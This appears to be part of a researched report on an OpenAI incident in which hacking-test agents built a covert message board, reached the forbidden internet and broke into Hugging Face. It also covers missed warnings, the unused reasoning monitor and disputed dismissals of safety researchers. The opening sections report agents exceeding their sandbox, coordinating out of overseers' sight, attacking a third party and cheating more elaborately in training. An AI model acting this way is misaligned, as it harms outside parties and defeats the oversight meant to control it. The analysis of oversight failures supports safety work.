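| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access | Neither account describes any response |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a hacking test whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test |
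| 5 July | After an internal service crashed, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it | They opened a security incident, took the service offline and made repairs, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | Another alert flagged unusual activity | They investigated and began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | They found evidence linking the agents to a break-in at Hugging Face | They informed Hugging Face |
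| 21 July | | OpenAI disclosed its involvement publicly |

The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked, but it did not know who was responsible. OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

The 27 June decision to continue the test is the closest parallel to Challenger. Someone had noticed the problem and traced it to its source two weeks before the first break-in at Hugging Face. It is less clear who decided to continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that on-call staff "determined" that the test could continue, whereas OpenAI wrote that they "advised" it, so it is unclear whether anyone more senior considered the question. OpenAI gave no reason for the advice, but its wording,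 that stopping "was not required", suggests that the test would continue unless someone made a case against it. For its most severe alerts, the company now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can quickly rule out a real problem.

On 5 July, the leaders responsible for the response lacked information that others at OpenAI already had. The company said that the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent" to them. One team had seen message-board activity in May, and responders had identified the board only eight days before 5 July. Without this information, the leaders treated the episode as a compromised service that needed repair. They repaired it, but within days the agents had found another way to communicate and reach the internet.

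Given that sequence, just stopping the test on 27 June probably would not have prevented the attack. Hacking tests stopped briefly in early July, but this made no lasting difference because nobody in charge understood what the agents had been doing. Escalating in May might have achieved more. According to OpenAI, the agents that rebuilt the message board in July came from a model trained while the first board was in use.

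### "Could have" and "should have"

OpenAI admitted in the blog post that "weaknesses in how we responded to and escalated early warning signs" had contributed to the incident. It was more guarded in the technical report, where it wrote that, with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The same sentence in the blog post uses "should have" instead of "could have".

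The difference matters because "could have" means only that an earlier response was possible, which is true of almost any accident. "Should have" means that the signals were good enough to act on and that OpenAI fell short of a standard. One word is weak evidence, since the company published both documents on the same day with the same remark about hindsight. But the blog post is the clearer admission, and it fits better with the events of 27 June, when staff had already connected the alert with the agents.

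OpenAI's planned changes give some idea of what was missing. The company said it would define which kinds of model behaviour staff must escalate, name the teams that must respond, and clarify who can pause a test or approve restarting it. It presented these as additions to an existing incident plan, so staff had some rules before July. However, the need to clarify who can pause a test suggests that not everyone knew.

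In August, OpenAI was still reviewing the "process and operating practices" that had shaped its response. That review could answer questions that the August accounts leave open, such as whom the team told in May and why on-call staff saw no need to stop in June.

### What staff have said about the causes

Some employees blame the company's priorities more than its procedures. The two who emailed executives months before the attack worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to the New York Times story in Business Standard, an Indian newspaper. Executives replied that the tests had to move quickly, and the employees said the company then added no further security measures. The New York Times had seen the messages, so its account of the exchange does not rely only on the employees' memory.

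OpenAI's own findings support their complaint. The company has software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags signs of misbehaviour, but it was not running on the tests that led to the attack. OpenAI calculated that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. The emails may have been about some other kind of monitoring, but if they were about this kind, executives had heard about the gap and left it open to save time.

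*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, cited five people familiar with the matter, who said that employees had taken security concerns to top leaders and the board since before late 2022. They also said that some employees came away believing that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. Will DePue, a researcher who resigned in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". Most of these warnings were about outsiders stealing OpenAI's secrets, not about its models escaping from tests, so they are evidence of how leaders treated security in general.

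OpenAI denies that it neglects such warnings. A spokesperson told Reuters that the company invests heavily in security, and that its recent actions showed the programme "identifying risks and responding decisively". One of Reuters' sources said that in August an executive had moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the New York Times story, reports a further reply from OpenAI that it takes every safety report seriously and has dedicated channels for raising concerns. It adds that Google, Meta and Anthropic had also disclosed cases in which their AI systems left a test environment and attacked other computers. OpenAI had the most such incidents, but its culture cannot be the whole explanation if companies with different cultures had them too.

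### Fear, habit, routing or misunderstanding

Poor routing of information is the best-supported explanation. According to OpenAI's own chronology, two parts of the company knew about the message board before 5 July, but the leaders of the July response were unaware of it. This could have happened without anyone deliberately keeping quiet. The team that saw the activity in May may have reported it to someone who did not pass it on, or may have considered it a research curiosity that did not concern the security staff.

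But better routing would not have been enough, because the responders on 27 June had the key facts and still saw no reason to stop. They seem not to have understood what those facts meant. OpenAI said that the wider implications of the message board "were not yet understood" in early July, and that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. A security specialist might see an intruder to shut out, while a researcher who studies AI behaviour might see models cooperating in ways that nobody had intended. The setting probably made the problem harder to recognise, because the agents were taking a hacking test and an alert about hacking could easily look like a sign that the test was working.

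Habit may have contributed to that misreading. AI developers often catch models cheating on their tasks, usually through simple shortcuts such as finding the answers on a public website. When OpenAI later reviewed one of the model's training runs, it found that more elaborate cheating had become increasingly common. This resembles the O-ring case, where each new sign of damage was only a little worse than damage people had already accepted. The early July episode also followed Vaughan's sequence fairly closely, from a sign of danger to a review to a decision to continue.

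The comparison is imperfect, because NASA's staff accepted worsening damage in formal reviews over several years and recorded their reasons. The warnings at OpenAI spanned eight weeks, and different people handled them. There is no sign that anyone knowingly relaxed a rule about agents communicating. On 5 July the responders treated what they found as a breach and tried to close it rather than accept it. To establish normalisation, OpenAI would have to show how its staff had dealt with milder cases in earlier months, and whether they had become less concerned over time.

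There is strong evidence that pressure to release on time influenced the executives' reply to the two employees, but not that it influenced the decision in June. The model mainly responsible for the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so no launch date depended on it directly. However, the same tests covered GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did release. A general habit of keeping tests moving could also have influenced staff who had no particular deadline in mind.

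In the published record, concerns failed to reach the right people or did not persuade them to act. There is no published evidence that anyone at OpenAI noticed the agents' behaviour and was afraid to report it. The employees known to have worried about monitoring did raise their concerns, in writing, with top executives.

It does not rule out fear either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that the technical report contained none of the employees' own reasoning. Without that reasoning, nobody outside the company can tell whether an on-call engineer thought the test was harmless or had doubts but preferred not to be the person who stopped it, because the chronology would contain the same line in either case. The Columbia investigators could tell the difference in Rocha's case because they had his unsent email and could ask him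 about it.

The only direct testimony about fear dates from after the attack. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, two of whom had worked on the investigation, and that their joint letter described current employees as "afraid to speak". Even if that is accurate, it cannot explain what on-call staff decided in June.

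## Dismissals that followed safety concerns, and their effect on colleagues

Suppose the evaluation engineer sends the log of her three failures to a friend at an outside safety organisation, who confirms that the model began an attack. She tells her manager, and two weeks later the company fires her for sharing confidential data. The company can truthfully say that she broke a rule, but she had also raised a safety concern.

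Her dismissal is retaliation only if the company fired her because she raised the concern. To decide that, we would have to know what the company would have done to a colleague who sent the same log to the same friend for another reason, such as getting help with a programming problem. If it would have fired the colleague too, the engineer's dismissal may be harsh, but it isn't retaliation. If it would only have warned the colleague, it fired the engineer for her concern. In that case the rule was a pretext, meaning a stated reason that hides the real one, even though she did break it.

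### Inferring a motive

Companies seldom admit to retaliation, so investigators have to infer it. They usually start by asking whether the employer knew about the concern, since it couldn't have retaliated otherwise. This can be hard to settle in a large company. For example, a manager who resents a safety warning might suggest that the security team check the messages of the engineer who raised it. The security team could then find a real breach and recommend dismissal without hearing about the warning.

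A dismissal soon after a safety concern is also evidence that the concern led to it, but the evidence is much weaker if the employee raised concerns often. If a company fires someone for an unrelated reason at a random point in a three-year period, and she raised only one concern in that time, the chance that her dismissal falls within the following two months is 2 in 36, or about 6%, so such a coincidence would look suspicious. But if a safety researcher raises a concern every two months, any dismissal will fall within two months after one, whatever the reason for it.

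The best evidence of whether someone was fired for raising concerns is usually how the company treated others who broke the same rule. Suppose 20 employees broke a rule about messaging outsiders, and five of them had also raised safety concerns. The company fires three of those five and no one else. If raising concerns made no difference, the chance that all three would come from that group is (5 × 4 × 3)/(20 × 19 × 18), or about 0.9%. But if the company searches only the phones of people it already distrusts, neither it nor anyone who reviews its decision will learn about the other 15.

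Finally, investigators test the company's stated reason for the dismissal. It may be false, rest on a rule that nobody enforced before, or change each time the company gives it. Even a false reason doesn't prove retaliation, because the company could be hiding another motive, such as a personal feud.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni studied chain-of-thought monitorability, which is how well people can catch a model misbehaving by reading its written reasoning. Korbak had researched why OpenAI's Astra-class models were harder to monitor in this way. He and Balesni had also helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a non-profit evaluation group that OpenAI had brought in to examine it. Wang co-led the programme that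 wrote safety cases, structured arguments that a model is safe. She also coined the term "pacing", which a petition for slower AI development later made popular.

The three researchers had been fighting to keep the workings of AI systems visible and open to outside inspection, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026). On 1 September, The Information published an article about the technique behind Astra and the concerns it had raised. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and looked for its source, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. That month, the company's security team called the three into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The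 team suspected them of passing details of model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, a safety organisation. Some of the chats were set to delete messages automatically after a certain time.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni each describe being given a different reason for their dismissal from OpenAI. Their accounts come from their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and from posts on X quoted in NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

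| | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR, with no details and nothing in writing | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still developing |
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked company secrets | He never shared such secrets, removed sensitive details from documents and checked with his managers |
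| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked; she opened a sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes |

According to Forlini, Korbak also said that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out.

### The letter and OpenAI's reply

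The three published their letter on 8 October. They addressed it to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council, which they said were responsible for overseeing safety. They denied being the source of The Information's article and said it had damaged their work to get companies to agree limits on models that people cannot monitor. They had also heard a rumour that they had shared a memo meant for the board. They wrote that nobody at OpenAI had raised this with them, so they had never had a chance to answer it.

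Most of the letter is about the colleagues they left behind. They wrote that until the week of the dismissals they "could raise safety concerns and disagree openly", and that OpenAI encouraged its staff to draw on outside experts. This is fairly strong evidence about the company's earlier culture, because people who have just lost their jobs have little reason to flatter their former employer. It also makes it harder to claim that OpenAI's staff had long been too frightened to speak. The three asked the company to let outside auditors work inside it as promised, to keep its models monitorable and to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups.

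OpenAI said on 1 October that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 7 October, a day before the letter became public, a research leader told staff in a memo that the company "strongly" agreed with the three researchers' recommendations and did not dismiss people for raising concerns. Two days later, OpenAI repeated this denial publicly. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI denies firing researchers over AI safety warnings* (2026) reports that the company said an internal investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the three had disclosed. The company also praised "their willingness to speak up and challenge ideas".

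OpenAI did not say what the breach was. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) noted that the company said only that its work required a high degree of trust. OpenAI told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their dealings with METR, an outside evaluation group. Korbak, however, said that his communication with METR was the only reason anyone gave him. Both statements could be true if OpenAI withheld some of its reasons from him. In that case, it would have dismissed him without letting him respond to them.

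OpenAI told its whole staff that it agreed with the dismissed researchers' recommendations on monitoring, which makes it less likely that it dismissed them to end the argument about monitoring. But its leaders may have shared the researchers' aims and still resented how much the researchers discussed those aims with outsiders.

### Congress steps in

Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 29 October, asking him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They sent the company 11 sets of questions, with a deadline of 13 November. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, the members asked what the three dismissed employees had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had fired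 anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies.

If OpenAI answers that last question fully, it could provide the comparison missing from the public record. The letter adds little evidence because it relies largely on press reports. Greg Casar, who led it, had called the dismissals "Outrageous" within days, when almost nothing about them was public.

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with outside assessors. In November the company announced its pilot with assessors from four organisations, so it did not abandon the idea, but the assessors' independence will depend on how much they can see and publish.

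### How an unexplained dismissal silences others

A chilling effect occurs when people stay silent because they have seen or heard what happened to someone who spoke up. Even a justified dismissal can have this effect, because colleagues may not know the company's reasons for it.

The engineer's earlier calculation shows how this can happen. She had a 5% chance of changing the outcome and put her chance of being penalized at 2%, so she spoke up. She would have stayed silent if she had put the chance of a penalty above 6.25%. Suppose she reached 2% by multiplying a 10% chance that her company punished people for raising concerns by a 20% chance that any given person who spoke up at such a company would suffer for it.

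The company then fires an outspoken safety researcher and gives no details. The engineer guesses that a company that punishes concerns has a 30% chance of doing something like this in any year. She gives other companies a 5% chance, since safety researchers sometimes break rules like anybody else. Her new estimate of the chance that her company punishes concerns is:

(0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 40%

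That raises her chance of a penalty from 2% to 8%. Her expected loss from speaking up is now $32,000, more than her expected gain of $25,000, so she keeps quiet. Her reasoning is sensible, and the company may have been right to fire the researcher. If it had shown her proof of misconduct that would have got anyone fired, she would have learned little about how it treats concerns and would probably still speak up.

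Unclear rules make matters worse. "If conduct that was considered normal last month now constitutes grounds for sudden dismissal," Korbak and colleagues wrote, employees are left guessing where the line is. Someone unsure of the line will tend to stay well away from it. A researcher at OpenAI who used to ask METR's staff for technical advice might stop contacting them altogether, even about matters nobody considers secret. The phone checks could add to this caution, since employees now know the security team may ask to read their private messages.

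OpenAI may have good reasons for saying so little, such as privacy and the risk of lawsuits. Publishing the evidence could also expose the secrets it was trying to protect. But it could publish its rule on which kinds of information staff may share, with whom and after whose approval, without discussing the three cases. That would remove much of the uncertainty.

It is not known how far the dismissals have silenced anyone at OpenAI. The main evidence is the letter from the researchers, who no longer work there. Wang wrote on X that the message to remaining staff was "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". She may be right, but a public warning can also frighten people who had not been worried. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed the petition on pacing, and none of the coverage of the dismissals suggests that the company punished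 people for signing. This is evidence against a general purge of critics, although signing alongside hundreds of colleagues is much safer than objecting alone.

### What the employer can say

AI companies hold secrets that could be dangerous if stolen or leaked. Somebody who stole a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, could run it without the developer's safeguards. Design details can also be harmful. The Astra design reportedly improves performance while making the model's reasoning less visible, so a leak could help rivals build models that are just as hard to monitor. The three researchers seem to accept much of this, as they complained that The Information's article had undermined their efforts to prevent a race to build such models.

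OpenAI also had grounds to take its internal security seriously. Free Press Journal reported that in autumn 2026 the authorities arrested another of its engineers, accused of bugging an executive meeting room. The Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November 2026 that the engineer had pleaded not guilty. The case has no known connection with the three researchers, but it makes a thorough leak investigation look less like an excuse.

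Raising a concern cannot excuse every breach of policy. If it did, an employee expecting discipline could protect himself by complaining about safety first. A researcher who sends secret designs to a trusted outsider is deciding alone that the outsider will keep them safe. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, argued that no law he knows of protects disclosures to private safety groups, and that the law probably shouldn't. In *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, Nolan (2026) reports that Bullock had no firm opinion on the dismissals because the facts were missing.

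Disappearing messages strengthen the company's case in one way, because they prevented it from checking what its employees had sent. A security team can reasonably be alarmed to find them on the phones of people who handle secrets. But many people use the setting simply for privacy, and the missing messages can't prove whether there was a leak.

This argument can't establish that OpenAI applied its rules evenly. Its staff dealt with METR and Redwood Research during an unprecedented official investigation, under policies that were still changing. Nolan pointed out that the company was separating permitted from forbidden sharing just as the industry was inviting such groups in. The dismissals would look selective if other employees on the investigation communicated in much the same way and kept their jobs, but OpenAI's decision would be easy to defend if only the three dismissed employees sent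 secret designs to an outsider.

### Other disputed departures

In April 2024, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on a team working to keep advanced AI safe, and his colleague Pavel Izmailov. The Information reported that both had allegedly leaked information. Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo criticising OpenAI's security and given it to the board after a serious security incident. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary of his account in *OpenAI #8*, OpenAI reprimanded him for going to the board, then looked for a reason to fire him. Aschenbrenner said the supposed leak was a harmless brainstorming document that he had sent to three outside researchers for comment.

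Aschenbrenner also said that the company told him it had fired him, rather than giving him a warning, because of the memo. If that is accurate, it is close to an admission of retaliation, even if he did break a rule. OpenAI told The New York Times in July 2024 that it appreciated the concerns he had raised but that they had not led to his departure. Office politics is a third possibility. Aschenbrenner had refused to sign the staff letter demanding that the board resign, and he was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove Altman. No independent party has established which explanation is correct.

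OpenAI's dismissal of Ryan Beiermeister, its vice-president for product policy, became public in February 2026. She had opposed a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotic content for adults. OpenAI said it fired her for sexually discriminating against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO, an American radio station. The company also said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. Unlike in the leak cases, the alleged misconduct has no connection with safety. In principle, that makes it easier to tell whether she was fired for misconduct or for her objections, but outsiders cannot see the personnel file that contains the evidence.

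Devin Kim, an engineer, joined Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, in 2024 and soon rose to a leadership position. In a lawsuit filed in a California state court on 9 June 2026, he says he repeatedly warned that the company was neglecting the safety of its chatbot, Grok. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), a Reuters story, Kim claims that Musk expected proper safety testing but that Kim's supervisor, the xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, rejected it. Kim also claims that Ba abruptly fired him in September 2025, just before he was due to present to company leaders on safety. xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, did not immediately comment.

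If Kim is right, the case shows that a manager can punish an employee for insisting on safety work even when the company's top executive wants it. But a lawsuit presents one side's version, and the timing could be a coincidence if Ba had already decided to let Kim go. The court can order both sides to produce the messages that would settle this. Kim now leads the non-profit Center for AI Safety, so the dismissal did not end his career in the field.

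In the most famous case, in late 2020, Google told Timnit Gebru, who co-led its team on the ethics of AI, to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of its Google authors. She replied with conditions, including that Google tell her who had reviewed the paper, and said that if Google did not meet them she would arrange a date to leave. She also sent an internal group an angry email about how the company treated women and minorities. Google answered that it was accepting her resignation immediately and that parts of the email were inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. Gebru said that she had not resigned and that Google had fired her.

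Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, said the paper ignored relevant research. He also said its authors had submitted it for internal review only a day before the deadline, when the company required two weeks. Some of Gebru's colleagues then published figures suggesting that nearly half of the papers submitted for internal review reached reviewers with a day's notice or less. More than 2,600 Google employees signed a protest letter. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised that the episode had led some staff to question their place at Google, and the company later changed some of its procedures. A dismissal can therefore lead colleagues to speak out as well as silence them, at least when they know enough about it to form an opinion.

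Attaullah Baig, a former security manager at WhatsApp, sued its owner, Meta, in a federal court in California in September 2025. He alleged that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to users' data, that he had warned executives including Mark Zuckerberg, and that Meta fired him in February 2025 for giving those warnings. Meta said that it fired him for poor performance and that he had distorted the facts. It also said that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal agency that handles such complaints, had dismissed his retaliation claim before he sued.

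### Which cases can outsiders judge?

Set against the four kinds of evidence, the cases look like this:

| Case | Did the employer know of the concern? | Does the timing fit? | Did it treat others differently? | Does the stated reason fail? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak, Wang and Balesni | Yes | Weak evidence, since they raised concerns as part of their work | Unknown | Unknown, as OpenAI has not given details |
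| Aschenbrenner | Yes | He says a reprimand followed the memo | He says such sharing was normal | Disputed |
| Beiermeister | Probably | She opposed a product that OpenAI was preparing to release | Unknown | Disputed, with no evidence published |
| Kim | He says so | By his account, yes | Unknown | xAI had not publicly given one when he sued |
| Gebru | Yes | Yes, within days | Colleagues' figures suggest so for the review deadline | In part |
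| Baig | He says so | He says so, but his warnings spanned several years | Unknown | Disputed |

Gebru's case is the only one outsiders can usefully judge, because both sides' emails became public and her colleagues supplied figures for comparison. The figures undermine Google's complaint about the deadline, but not its complaint about her email to colleagues, and they don't show that Google would have kept another manager who had sent an ultimatum. Her departure clearly resulted from the dispute over the paper and the way she protested about it. Whether Google objected more to her criticism or to her manner is a matter of opinion.

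The evidence does not yet show whether the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in 2026 were whistleblowers or leakers. The company knew about their safety concerns, but that would be true of almost anyone in their jobs. The answer depends on what they sent to Greenblatt and METR, what OpenAI's policies said on the day they sent it, and whether the company let other people do the same.

Kim's and Baig's lawsuits are more likely to produce answers. Baig's lawyers may have the easier comparison to make, because Meta dismissed him during a large round of job cuts that it said targeted low performers. They could ask whether employees with similar ratings who had not raised concerns kept their jobs. Companies often settle such suits, though, and a settlement would probably keep that information private.

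Wang saw a pattern in OpenAI's cases, writing that the three were not the first "to be pushed out of OpenAI under suspicious circumstances". Several similar complaints are more worrying than one, but nobody can calculate from them whether raising a concern makes dismissal more likely. Journalists report the dismissal of an outspoken safety researcher and ignore the many who speak out and keep their jobs, as well as the quiet employees whom the company fires for leaking. The calculation would require knowing how many people are in those other groups.

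### How often people report retaliation

Surveys cover far more people than the famous cases, but their results vary widely. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American non-profit, regularly asks employees whether they have reported misconduct and what happened afterwards. In its 2020 survey, 79% of American employees who had reported misconduct said they had suffered retaliation, compared with 44% in 2017 and about 20% in 2013.

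Retaliation in American workplaces is unlikely to have almost quadrupled in seven years. Changes in who answered the survey and how it reached them could explain part of the rise, and people may also have started to apply the word "retaliation" to more things. In *Blowing the Whistle* (2011), the US Merit Systems Protection Board reported a steadier rate among federal employees. In both 1992 and 2010, about a third of those who thought they had been identified as the source of a report also perceived threats or acts of reprisal.

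People who expose serious fraud seem to fare worse. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined frauds at large American companies in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). In 82% of the cases with a named employee whistleblower, that person alleged that they were fired, quit under duress or had their responsibilities significantly altered. These were unusual people in very public cases, so the figure can't be used to predict what happens when an engineer reports a strange test result to her manager.

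All of these figures depend on people's own accounts, which can be wrong in either direction. Someone who gets a poor review after reporting a problem may blame the report when the review was fair. Another employee may never discover that a project lead passed her over because she had once delayed a launch. Surveys of current employees can also miss people who lost their jobs and have not found new ones, and those people may have suffered the most. A survey that counts cold looks from colleagues as retaliation will find much more of it than one that counts only dismissals and demotions.

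None of these surveys measured retaliation at AI companies specifically, so a safety researcher estimating her own risk has little evidence beyond what she has seen happen to colleagues. For many at OpenAI, the most vivid recent example is three people who left the company without a public explanation of what they had done.

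## Exit agreements, confidentiality rules and whistleblower law

The documents a former employee signed may still keep her quiet, even though the company can no longer give her a poor review. She probably signed them on her first or last day, without any particular safety concern in mind.

### Terms that keep people quiet

Suppose the evaluation engineer resigns after the launch and wants to tell people about the three failures. The confidentiality duties she accepted when she joined forbid her to reveal what she learned at work, including the log. She may also have signed a non-disparagement clause, a promise not to criticise the company. Such a clause can cover true statements that reveal no secrets, so she might not even be free to say she thinks the company tests its models too hastily.

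Companies can define confidential information very broadly. Saunders's *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* gives the example of a company whose staff openly admit to one another that they don't care whether its AI makes fair decisions. An employee could not repeat this outside the company, although it would tell a competitor nothing about how the technology works. People may also say less than their contracts allow. In a discussion simeon_c started on the internet forum LessWrong, one commenter said that people who sign these agreements find the legal position so unclear that they share almost nothing about the organisation.

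A company can use employees' equity, meaning shares or similar rights to its profits, to threaten them. Equity normally belongs to employees once they have stayed long enough for it to "vest", so people who leave before then have less at stake. Coxon, an AI researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left before any of his equity vested and so had nothing to gain by inflating the company's value.

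Even vested equity can leave people dependent on a former employer, because they can't freely sell shares in a private company. In at least two sales that OpenAI arranged, former employees could sell up to $2 million of equity and current employees up to $10 million, according to a CNBC report quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*. In July 2026, Ho, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2026) that his locked-up equity was a "huge proportion of my net worth" and that he was "stressing about what's going to happen to it". Someone in his position has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, though he didn't suggest that OpenAI had threatened him.

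### What OpenAI asked leavers to sign

In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a restrictive exit agreement. It forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives or to acknowledge that the agreement existed, according to the extracts in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Anyone who refused risked losing vested equity. In two cases Vox examined, the employee had seven days to decide. Business Insider reported that Chambord Benton-Hayes, an employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

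The secrecy clause made the non-disparagement agreement more harmful, because outsiders could not tell whether former employees who did not criticise OpenAI were satisfied or had signed away the right to complain.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked in OpenAI's governance division, resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly. In a statement reproduced by Mowshowitz, he said the paperwork and his communications with OpenAI made clear that he would lose his vested equity in 60 days if he didn't sign the paperwork. He and his wife decided that his freedom to speak was worth more. In the discussion begun by simeon_c, he wrote that the equity was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. He still couldn't say everything, because he remained bound by the confidentiality duties he had accepted on joining.

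Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on X that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He called the provision embarrassing and said he hadn't known about it. Vox then published company documents from April 2023 that he had signed. He therefore had the opportunity to read the relevant passage, though his signature doesn't prove that he did. In a 2025 court filing connected with Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, a former employee also disputed Altman's account of what he knew (Fortune, 2025).

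OpenAI reversed the policy within about a week of the first report. On 23 May it told former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units", whether or not they had signed, according to a CNBC story carried by NBC Los Angeles. Kokotajlo got his equity back. OpenAI also promised to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release former staff from them, unless the clause was mutual. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised for "the distress this has caused great people".

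The release was incomplete. OpenAI told some former employees by email only that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, a position it could later change. Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked there in 2017, noticed that his email allowed him to criticise OpenAI but not to reveal that he had once promised not to. He had to ask OpenAI for permission to mention the promise, and it agreed.

OpenAI's strongest defence is that it never carried out the threat, but an employee leaving in 2023 could not have known that it never would. Suppose the engineer has $2 million in vested equity and thinks there is a 2% chance that the company will take it if she speaks out. Her expected loss is $40,000, the same as in the earlier calculation, where she stayed silent because she expected to gain only $25,000 from speaking.

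One person who signed, Beth Barnes, who left OpenAI and now leads METR, said that fear of a financial penalty had never affected her decisions. She was fairly sure it had never occurred to her that OpenAI could take her equity, and she thought ordinary confidentiality agreements discouraged criticism more. This is only one account, but those agreements remained in force after OpenAI dropped the clause that had caused the scandal.

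### The complaint to the SEC

Some OpenAI whistleblowers argued that the company's agreements were illegal. A letter sent on their behalf on 1 July 2024 asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, to enforce its rules against agreements that discourage people from raising concerns with regulators. The letter referred to a formal complaint they had already filed, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment for Business Insider's *Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC* (2024), and the SEC would not confirm that a complaint existed.

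In a letter to Altman, Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) asked how many employees since the start of 2023 had sought OpenAI's permission to give information to federal authorities, and whether the company had agreed. Requiring employees to get permission would defeat much of the purpose of going to a regulator, because the employer would learn in advance who was complaining and about what.

But a successful SEC complaint would have done little for the evaluation engineer. The agency's whistleblower rules cover violations of securities law, such as misleading investors, and a model that sometimes helps a hacker isn't in itself one.

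### The right to warn

Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind proposed a broader remedy in June 2024. Four of them still worked at OpenAI, and all four signed anonymously. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) asked advanced AI companies to:

1. stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and stop punishing such criticism by interfering with vested equity;
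2. set up a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation;
3. support a culture of open criticism, in which staff may raise such concerns publicly as long as they protect trade secrets;
4. promise not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024) was sceptical. It pointed out that Kokotajlo had made only one specific complaint in the accompanying New York Times story, which was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing. Microsoft denied this. The article acknowledged that confidentiality agreements might explain why the signatories offered so little detail.

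Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, objected that the letter would give safety staff "carte blanche" to reveal whatever they personally thought was justified. He supported some form of whistleblower protection, but warned that confidential information from a leading AI company could be "outright dangerous" in the wrong hands. He also expected product teams to stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings if those staff reserved the right to go public. He would have preferred a narrower request covering only discussions of risk that revealed nothing confidential.

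His objection applies mainly to the fourth request. Saunders, who signed the letter, reads the first request as covering opinions and public information, and the third as excluding trade secrets. Only the fourth covers all confidential information related to a concern, and it applies only as a last resort. He imagines an employee who uses the company's anonymous process, waits the promised 30 days without an answer and then talks to a reporter, revealing as little as possible.

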